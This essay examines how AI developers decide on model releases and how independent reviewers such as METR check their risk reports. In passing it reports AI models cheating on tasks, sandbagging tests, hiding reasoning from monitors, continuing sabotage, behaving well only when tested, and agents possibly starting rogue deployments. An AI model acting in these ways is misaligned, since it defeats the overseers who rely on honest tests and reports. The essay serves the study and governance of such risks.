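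The advantage may depend on the task, because researchers who used a computerised business game instead of a written case got different results. The quality of a business plan is also partly a matter of opinion. The lower satisfaction is a problem if the same people have to review another model next month. A company could keep the longer exercise for major releases, where avoiding a bad decision matters much more than keeping reviewers satisfied.

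These groups did agree in the end, which suggests that the harm comes less from agreement itself than from aiming for it from the start.

### Is it real, and what should the company do?

Reviewers may agree that a fault is real but disagree about what to do. If the company asks them only whether to delay the release, it combines the two questions, and the answer can misrepresent what they think. Suppose three reviewers believe that a delay is justified only if the model really switched off its log and the fault is serious enough to fix before release.

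| | Did the model switch off the log? | Would that be serious enough to delay? | Delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Project engineer | No | Yes | No |
| Product manager | Yes | No | No |

Two of the three reviewers think the model did it, and two think that doing it would justify a delay, yet they vote two to one against delaying. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, because the same thing can happen when several judges decide a case. If the company records only the final vote, a later reader could easily conclude that most reviewers thought the concern was unfounded.

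The paradox shows that the company should record both answers, but not whether it should delay. The first answers a question of fact, so the reviewers can look for a test that would settle it. The second involves how much harm customers might suffer, how much a delay would cost and how much risk is acceptable. More testing may not settle that, and engineers have no special authority over it.

It also helps to decide whether the fault is real before anyone estimates how long a repair would take. A manager who wants to keep the release date then has to argue openly for accepting the risk, and can't as easily deny that it exists. An executive who has to write "the fault is real and we accept it" also knows what they are deciding. This won't work perfectly, since everyone involved knows that a serious finding could delay the release.

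### Recorded dissent and escalation

A group that can't agree can still make a decision, record who objected and why, and let the objector appeal to someone more senior. NASA has a formal process for this. Under the older version, which NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* explains, a team member could agree with a decision, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and submit a dissenting opinion. The second option is useful because most disagreements don't justify an appeal. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, write in *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) that the dissenter must believe the decision needs to change for the good of NASA, which covers safety, the mission and the individual project.

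Under NASA's project rules, the two sides in a dispute jointly write down the facts they agree on, their positions, their reasons and their recommendations. The document goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is also told about the dispute. The managers' decision goes into the project's record. A dissenter who still disagrees can keep appealing, as far as the head of NASA.

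NASA has called its dissent process Formal Dissent since August 2020, according to its governance handbook (2023). A training presentation, NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023), tells staff that everyone is responsible for raising any substantive dissent. Someone with a safety concern can go first to a safety lead or branch head rather than to the manager who made the decision.

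NASA's decision in June 2006 to launch the shuttle Discovery shows how recorded dissent can work. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, opposed the launch because foam insulation might break off the fuel tank. Foam had fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia three years earlier. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They put their objections in writing but didn't appeal, because the astronauts could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Griffin was willing to risk the vehicle, partly because a delay would have put more pressure on the remaining flights needed to finish the station. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

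One safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right, but he knew exactly what his experts feared, unlike the officials who approved the Challenger launch. The three men agreed about the danger but not about whether to accept it, so Griffin could decide without first persuading anybody that the foam was harmless.

A formal dissent process doesn't guarantee that anyone will listen. *Stifling Dissent*, by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an American watchdog, describes the channels US agencies offer for dissent. Some only inform leaders of a dissenting view, while others are used to investigate the dispute and reach a conclusion. The second kind exists mostly at agencies where disagreements are technical. POGO found few public cases in which a dissent channel had led to a change or a serious rethink, though successful dissents may be less likely to become public.

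An AI company would usually need the second kind, because leaders who only receive a tester's objection may have no way of telling whether it is right. If the company can release the model while an appeal is still open, the appeal may end too late to prevent harm. A company could require a written reply before release, with a short deadline so that an objector couldn't delay the release indefinitely.

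The company could also add the written objections to the list of past concerns and outcomes that it needs for judging its own reviews.

### Who decides at the AI companies

A single decision-maker can act faster than a voting group, give a specialist's view more weight, and take responsibility for the result. If the five reviewers described earlier report honestly, that person can stop 97% of faulty models by holding any model that at least two of them object to. But the decision-maker can also choose how many objections are enough after learning how many there are. An executive who gets two objections and then decides that three are needed lowers that figure to 84%.

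At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive names makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each covered model and recommends what to do. If the group can't agree, its chair decides the recommendation. The chief executive can reject the advice, accept any remaining risk, or decide without the group, so the group can't stall a decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions and ask for reports, and the board can reverse them.

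Some of these rules help reviewers resist pressure. The group must be confident that the model's protections are good enough before recommending release, so an objector doesn't have to prove that they will fail. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some exceptions for sensitive information. That makes it harder to overrule the group without anyone noticing.

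Other rules could make the group less independent. The chief executive or their delegate appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, so a member who wants another term has a reason not to object too often. OpenAI also asks the group to keep any further measures as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This is sensible advice for choosing a remedy, but it could lead members to think about disruption while they are still judging the danger.

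The framework covers only three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Sycophancy, for example, falls outside it.

OpenAI strengthened the board's role before it wrote these rules. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), it made the Safety and Security Committee an independent oversight committee with the authority to delay a release, chaired by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter. But the committee can delay a release only if it hears about a problem in time. Reversing a decision after release may come too late for people who have already used the model.

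*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks. The *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, refers readers to the 2025 rules for details of who approves a release. It also gives the board of OpenAI's Irish company a role in overseeing risk in the European Union.

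In November, OpenAI announced that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It said its conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. "May" leaves it unclear whether the group sees every decision to start using a model internally. OpenAI had written in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September that it was working on a framework for safety cases, which could settle this. When it held back GPT-6.1 Astra that month, it didn't say publicly what the group had recommended.

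In the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of rules on dangerous models, Anthropic gave the final decision to its chief executive and its "responsible scaling officer", the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Staff first wrote a report on the model's abilities or protections, and other teams, and sometimes outside experts, commented on it. The two then decided whether to go ahead. Before going ahead, they had to send their decision, the report and the comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the board's members.

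If either of two people can refuse a release, and each judges as well as the reviewers in the earlier example, they will block 91% of faulty models and 19% of sound ones. Those figures assume that the two judge independently, but these two would have read the same report, so the second person would add less than the figures suggest. Anthropic's board had an advantage over OpenAI's because it was due to receive the comments as well as the conclusion before the company went ahead.

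Google DeepMind relied on committees. Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council approved the plan for any model that reached a warning threshold. The September 2025 version required the appropriate body to find a safety case adequate before a model that had reached a dangerous level of ability could be generally released. Outsiders can't tell from either requirement whether one member could block a release, or who would decide if the members disagreed.

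Companies often revise their safety frameworks, so the arrangements at Anthropic and Google DeepMind may have changed. The wording also matters to outsiders, who can't easily hold a committee to its rules without knowing what they are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of 12 companies, notes that new laws increasingly treat these frameworks as a way to hold developers accountable.

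### Anthropic's decision to publish without consensus

In 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative, such as undermining the people who oversee it. The report mainly covered Claude Opus 4 and concluded that the risk of such actions contributing to a catastrophe was very low, but not completely negligible. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and the outside organisation METR reviewed the report, and Anthropic revised it several times in response. Both reviewers eventually endorsed its risk estimate but questioned some of its arguments and evidence.

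The main report team didn't accept every criticism. They thought more discussion could have settled some disagreements, but preferred to publish rather than wait for consensus on difficult questions. Anthropic published both reviews alongside the report and described some possible improvements in an appendix.

Publishing the reviews was probably more useful to readers than publishing a report that everyone could sign. To get unanimous agreement, the writers might have replaced a disputed claim with a vague one, and readers would not have known that anyone disputed it. The reviews also let outsiders see that people had reached the same conclusion while disagreeing about how well the evidence supported it. This matters because a conclusion that depends on a weak argument may not hold for the next model.

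The decision was easier than one about a release, though. Claude Opus 4 was already in public use, the report was a practice exercise that Anthropic's policy didn't yet require, and the reviewers agreed about the overall level of risk. Waiting for consensus would have delayed the report without making anyone safer in the meantime. If a company releases a new model while its reviewers still disagree about whether it is dangerous, the model's users bear the risk that the objectors are right.

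## How much does independent review add?

Anthropic's internal reviewers and METR both accepted the conclusion of the pilot sabotage report, but their agreement doesn't show whether Anthropic needed METR's review. A second reviewer is useful for finding faults that the first one missed, but even a very skilled reviewer may miss most of the same faults.

An outside reviewer can add more than a second internal team, even if the outsider is less skilled. Suppose a company's first review catches 70 out of 100 faulty models. A second team of employees is equally skilled but shares most of the first team's assumptions, so it catches only 20% of the remaining 30, or six. An outside reviewer knows less about the models and would catch only 40 of the 100. But if the outsider's mistakes are unrelated to the company's, they also catch 40% of the remaining 30, or 12, twice as many as the second team.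 That advantage shrinks if the outsider reads the same summaries, trusts the same tests or needs the company's goodwill.

### Five degrees of independence

Independent review means assessment by people who did not build the model and whose pay and standing do not depend on its release. Few reviews of AI models fully meet that definition. The table ranks five kinds of reviewer from least to most independent and gives the usual arrangement for each.

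| Reviewer | Who chooses them | Who pays | Who grants access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second team in the company | Executives | The company | Executives | Executives |
| Internal auditors who report to the board | The board and executives | The company | The board, which can order staff to cooperate | The board |
| An outsider the company picks | The company | The company or charitable donors | The company | Often the company, through a right of approval |
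| An outsider someone else picks | A regulator, trust or similar body | Ideally a common fund | The law or a prior agreement | Whoever appointed the reviewer |
| A public authority | The government | Taxpayers | The law, or the company if it cooperates voluntarily | The authority, within secrecy rules |

Employees on a second team usually see more information than other reviewers, but they have the same employer as the people they criticise. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk on the pilot report, Anthropic's Sam Bowman said that the Alignment Stress-Testing team had all the information the writers had and checked their facts. When Anthropic published its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, that team already had the passages hidden from the public, while outside reviewers were still waiting for them.

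Many large companies also have internal auditors who report to the board. Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, argued in 2023 that leading AI developers should have them too. An executive can't easily suppress a finding that goes straight to the directors, though this helps little if the directors are just as eager to release the model.

A company that picks its own outside reviewer can choose someone sympathetic, limit what they see and never invite them back. Developers also judge when outside testing would be most useful. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, writes that they bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals".

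Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may request an outside review of the company's risk reports, so it could take this choice away from executives. But thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust hadn't requested one for the August 2026 report, and thinks it should at least do so for the next.

Public authorities can publish findings that a company would rather not draw attention to. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued sabotage in tests about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and was also more likely to produce output that misrepresented its reasoning. The institute relies on companies to give it access voluntarily, while the European Commission can demand access under the EU's AI Act and appoint independent experts to examine a model.

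A reviewer can be formally independent and still do a poor job. Haddon-Cave found that the company QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case, had supported the work without reading BAE's reports. Public authorities can fail too. Before two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, the American aviation regulator had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing's own employees.

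### Auditors who need their clients

Financial auditors have had this problem for much longer than AI reviewers. A company normally chooses and pays the accountants who check its books, and can replace them. In 2006, Don Moore, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues argued that much of the resulting bias is unconscious. An auditor who wants to keep a client accepts a doubtful but defensible figure one year, then finds it harder to object to a slightly worse one the next. They called this "moral seduction", and it resembles the way NASA's engineers came to accept O-ring damage. If the researchers are right, tougher punishments will have a limited effect, because auditors who think they are being fair don't expect to be punished.

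Their article was mainly theoretical, but an experiment that Moore, Max Bazerman and George Loewenstein described in 2002 supports it. They asked 139 professional auditors to judge five ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company that produced the accounts had hired them, and the rest imagined working for another company that did business with it. The first group was about 30% more likely to approve the accounts. The effect might be stronger with a real client, who could drop an auditor for a harsh answer, but real auditors also have to worry about lawsuits and their reputations.

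The best evidence that changing these arrangements can help comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to have a yearly audit but each chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories, published in 2013, and left about half of them under this system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had engineers repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors for accuracy.

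Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report that a reading met the limit when it didn't. The factories responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters. The same audit firms reported more truthfully under the new system than under the old one, so better auditors don't explain the difference.

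Duflo and her colleagues changed several things at once, so their experiment doesn't show how much random assignment would have achieved by itself. Many of the false readings were probably deliberate, which makes the experiment better evidence about incentives than about unconscious bias. A chimney's emissions are also easier to recheck than a judgement that a model is unlikely to sabotage its developer. Still, another reviewer could repeat a random sample of the tests behind that judgement, and AI companies could pay into a fund that assigns the reviewers.

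Unlike the Gujarat auditors, METR doesn't accept payment for assessing the risks of AI models. But companies give it access to their models and free use of them, which it also needs for its other research. A company that disliked METR's conclusions could make its work much harder by withdrawing them.

### METR and Anthropic's internal critics

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR's review ran alongside Anthropic's internal one. Anthropic gave METR a draft of the risk report on 20 August 2025 and, soon after, a draft of the internal review by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. METR also saw sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests and the evidence behind Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 4 fell below its threshold for dangerous autonomy. It could ask Anthropic staff questions in a shared chat channel.

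Reading the internal review so early probably saved METR time, but it could also have steered METR towards the same concerns. A company that wants two independent opinions could keep the reviewers from seeing each other's work until both have written down their first impressions.

METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including one about the model's written reasoning, which developers check for signs of bad intentions. A model that is penalised in training for writing down a plan to cheat may learn to cheat without writing it down. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

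This is the clearest benefit of the outside review. The internal reviewers had access to the same information, but apparently no one noticed the mistake until METR pressed for details. The mistake seems to have come from a misunderstanding among Anthropic's staff, so it may have had nothing to do with bias. But people who expect a reassuring answer are less likely to check it, and METR had less reason to assume this one was right.

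METR disagreed with the final report on the same issue. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might not need visible reasoning for something simple, such as recognising a test and behaving well during it. METR was therefore slightly less confident in the conclusion, but still judged the risk low because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

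An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, compared with three and nine in the published version. Some of the final issues were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than the difference suggests. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) also describes larger changes. Drafting the report and working with METR and an internal review team led Anthropic to substantially revise its account of how a model could cause harm. Anthropic also changed its training to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. The report doesn't separate METR's contribution from the internal team's.

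METR could also assess Anthropic's redactions for the public more credibly than the company's employees could. It found them small, clearly marked and mostly justified. It asked Anthropic to summarise the redacted evidence about how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and Anthropic added a description of what it had shared.

METR reviewed two more of Anthropic's reports in 2026, both covering Claude Opus 4.6.

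| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk under review | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Dates | 20 August to 28 October | 11 February to 12 March | 6 March to 8 May |
| Private evidence | Full report, internal review, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | Full report, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Survey questions, summaries of follow-up messages, monitoring results, internal review |
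| Conclusion | Risk is low | Risk is very low but not negligible, though several supporting claims are weak | Risk is very low, but Anthropic's evidence doesn't establish it |
| Response from Anthropic | Revised its account of training and addressed many other objections | Made revisions that removed two significant and six minor objections | Was expected to correct the survey summary, which would remove one significant and one minor objection |

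In March, METR was unsure about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests, partly because of what METR had found in its own work. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR set up and checked the two sets of runs differently. Still, an outsider who runs tests can find problems that someone who only reads the company's argument would miss.

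METR also responded unusually well to a correction from Anthropic. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was worryingly good at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, but then told METR privately that the experiment had flaws and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. A reviewer hoping for good news could easily have drawn only the first conclusion.

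METR published its reviews of both the original and the revised reports in 2026, and advised people to read the reviews of the originals. Readers can therefore see which weaknesses Anthropic fixed only after an outsider pointed them out. METR was also willing to call the company's evidence inadequate, as in its May review, which criticised Anthropic's staff survey. But METR agreed with the overall conclusion all three times, so we can't tell from these reviews what would happen if it thought a model was too dangerous to release.

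### What Anthropic could still control

METR acknowledged in 2025 that it had to assume Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith, and that its methods wouldn't withstand a developer who tried to game the review. It couldn't check Anthropic's estimates of computing power directly. It got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers to its checklist, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That person's account broadly matched the company's. If one in five employees knew something that contradicted the answers, one interview would have a 20% chance of reaching such an employee, and five would have a 67% chance.

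All three reviews also came after release. By METR's March review, Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident, and METR wrote that it would have been less confident without that record. Executives deciding whether to release a model don't have such a record, so METR's agreement in March doesn't show that it would have agreed with the release in February. The record is also weaker evidence about sabotage than about flattery, because successful sabotage may leave no obvious signs.

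METR had signed a confidentiality agreement that let Anthropic check its reviews before publication. In October 2025, both sides understood that the check was meant to protect secrets, and Anthropic made no changes. For the 2026 reviews, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. It never used the veto, and the only edit made the description of how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's less specific. METR wants future agreements to cover only the removal of sensitive information.

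A company's veto over publishing a review does more damage if nobody would notice that a review was withheld. Suppose a reviewer is as accurate as the earlier test, which 90% of sound models and 20% of faulty ones pass. A favourable review then lowers a 10% chance of a fault to about 2%. But if the company can quietly consult three independent reviewers and publish only a favourable review, a faulty model will get at least one approval 49% of the time, and a sound one almost always will. A published approval then lowers the chance of a fault only to about 5%.

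Throughout both 2026 reviews, Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was examining the reports, so if a review had never appeared, people could have asked why.

### Reviews since May 2026

METR negotiated better terms for its next large project, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that such agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but couldn't make one that would survive serious efforts to stop it.

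None of the four companies had a right to approve the public report, but each could remove its own confidential information or leave the project without an announcement. If a company with alarming results had left, the report would have covered only the others, and readers might not have known that one was missing. Four large developers stayed, which limits how much a departure could have distorted the findings.

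METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships had affected its work. It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that wasn't easy to defend or very relevant to its main conclusions. A careful writer would drop such a claim anyway, so these omissions are a problem only if METR was more willing to keep equally weak claims that flattered a company.

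These terms haven't become standard. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, noting that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. It published an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August and an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, on the day Anthropic launched the model. METR lists no review of an Anthropic risk report after the one in May.

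*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's commitment to "work towards a practice of" seeking thorough public reviews from outsiders. Anthropic hasn't promised to have every risk report reviewed, and it could keep this commitment for years without getting another review.

METR has been moving away from reviewing one model at a time. In a progress report, METR (2026) called regular assessments of a whole company much more promising for finding misaligned behaviour than assessments at public release. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and a regular assessment isn't tied to a launch date. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* reports a second such exercise, covering August to October 2026. It recommends that assessors examine a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training could be hiding signs of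 worse problems.

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

METR had Anthropic's cooperation, whereas *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* shows what outsiders can do with little more than a published document. Six people each worked about one day a week for three months, which adds up to roughly four months of full-time work for one person. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim for them before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

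DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. It claimed that to do this, a model would need to be as good as the best humans at acting unnoticed and have some awareness of its own situation. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* praised DeepMind's argument as clearer than most public justifications for releasing a model, but found gaps in nearly every part of it. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm" or explained whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind had listed several doubts about its own argument without estimating how much risk they left. It also hadn't described what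 would make the case out of date, even though developers are likely to want models that are more aware of their situation, since that awareness makes them more useful.

The reviewers then examined DeepMind's claim that people under ordinary supervision can't cause severe harm, from which it had concluded that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. They found a short comparison with human employees but no worked examples or data. They offered two counterexamples, both accidents that required no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

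Knight Capital is a weak example, because its loss falls well short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. The CrowdStrike accident is a better one, because it shows that one bad change can do enormous damage if it passes the normal checks. DeepMind could reply that a model trying to cause harm on purpose would have to get past people who might be looking for sabotage, but it still needed to explain why a model couldn't get such a change approved.

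The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases:

- **The tests** covered too few situations, and DeepMind hadn't ruled out that the model had deliberately performed badly. Watching a model fail some tasks also can't prove that it lacks a dangerous ability.
- **Human supervision** may work less well on AI than on employees, because a model can act faster and produce more work than people can check. Supervisors also get tired, and they may trust the machine too much.
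- **Testing the product** isn't enough by itself. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power also examine how an organisation works and how it built the product.

They judged that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did poorly on those particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use.

It is unclear whether DeepMind relied on this safety case to release Gemini 2.5 or wrote it only as research. The reviewers judged it by the standards of a release decision, so some of the gaps they found may be reasonable in a research paper. Their review also appeared about a year after DeepMind's paper, too late to affect the release, and it reports no changes DeepMind made in response.

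The reviewers concluded that outside review is valuable and that their method, Assurance 2.0, worked. They had some incentive to think so, since one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped to create it. They also didn't compare it with an ordinary careful reading. But readers can check the most basic gaps themselves, such as whether DeepMind defined "severe harm".

### Delay, secrecy and unfamiliarity

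METR's three reviews took between four and ten weeks. In the earlier example, out of every 100 faulty models, an outsider catches 12 that the company would otherwise have missed or released. If one model in ten is faulty, the company has to send about 83 models for review to catch one extra fault. Delaying each by four weeks would add up to more than six years per extra fault caught. If the outsider does most of the work during development and adds only three days at the end, the total falls to about eight months. The case for review would then be much stronger, though a company would still need to consider the fault serious enough to justify the delay.

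Reviewers can't always start early, because a model can change until shortly before release. The reviewers of DeepMind's case also point out that working closely with a developer can save time. If they had been able to exchange questions and answers with DeepMind, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information, instead of spending weeks reconstructing what DeepMind may already have had.

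Secrecy is harder to deal with, because detailed tests of whether a model can help make a weapon could help someone make one, and training methods are valuable to competitors. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a developer's tests may be impossible to repeat if the tests rely on secret techniques or on systems the developer can't safely share. A company can show a few trusted reviewers the full evidence and publish only the parts that aren't sensitive, as Anthropic did. The public then has to trust the reviewers, so it matters more who chose them.

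Outsiders also raise objections that an employee could have answered immediately. In March 2026, METR questioned why Opus 4.6 refused fewer requests to help with safety research than earlier models. It dropped the objection once Anthropic explained the cause. METR also suggested checking whether the model wrote down its reasons for cheating in one test, and Anthropic replied that the model generally did. Both exchanges took up staff time, and neither revealed a fault.

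But the question about training pressure must have looked much the same before Anthropic investigated it. Nobody could have known beforehand which of METR's questions would uncover a mistake, so a company that answers only the ones it finds sensible will lose some of the benefit of outside review. The Frontier Model Forum's view that outside assessments should add to internal ones, not replace them, seems right, because employees know where to look and outsiders are more likely to ask about things that employees think they already know.

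### What companies have to do, and what they have promised

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits the companies that sign it to having qualified outsiders evaluate their most powerful models. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it is following the AI Act. The two main exceptions are for models that are similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, and for companies that searched early for an evaluator and found nobody suitable, for example after a public call lasting 20 working days.

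The second exception is understandable, since few organisations can do this work, but it also gives a company that doesn't want a reviewer a reason to set demanding qualifications. Under the code, the company still chooses the evaluator, which was the main weakness of Gujarat's old system.

Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028, but Gujarat's experience suggests that requiring audits may achieve little by itself. Gujarat had required its factories to have audits since 1996, yet most of the factories that exceeded the pollution limit still received a clean report. The effect in Illinois will depend heavily on who selects and pays the auditors, and on whether anyone rechecks their work.

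In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Embedded evaluators could address several of the problems METR described, because they could examine a model before release, talk to many employees instead of one, and look at records that nobody had selected for them. METR says it did something similar on a small scale earlier in 2026, when it tried to defeat Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents in an embedded exercise that an Anthropic employee had proposed.

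Working inside the company could also make evaluators less independent. They will eat lunch with the project team, hear its explanations first and perhaps hope the company will hire them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faces the same problem with the inspectors it stations at power plants, so it normally moves them after seven years at most. Those inspectors also work for the government, so a plant can't replace them if it dislikes their findings.

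Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published a report by an embedded evaluator yet. Neither company has made clear who will choose the evaluators, whether it can remove them, or whether they can publish findings it disputes.
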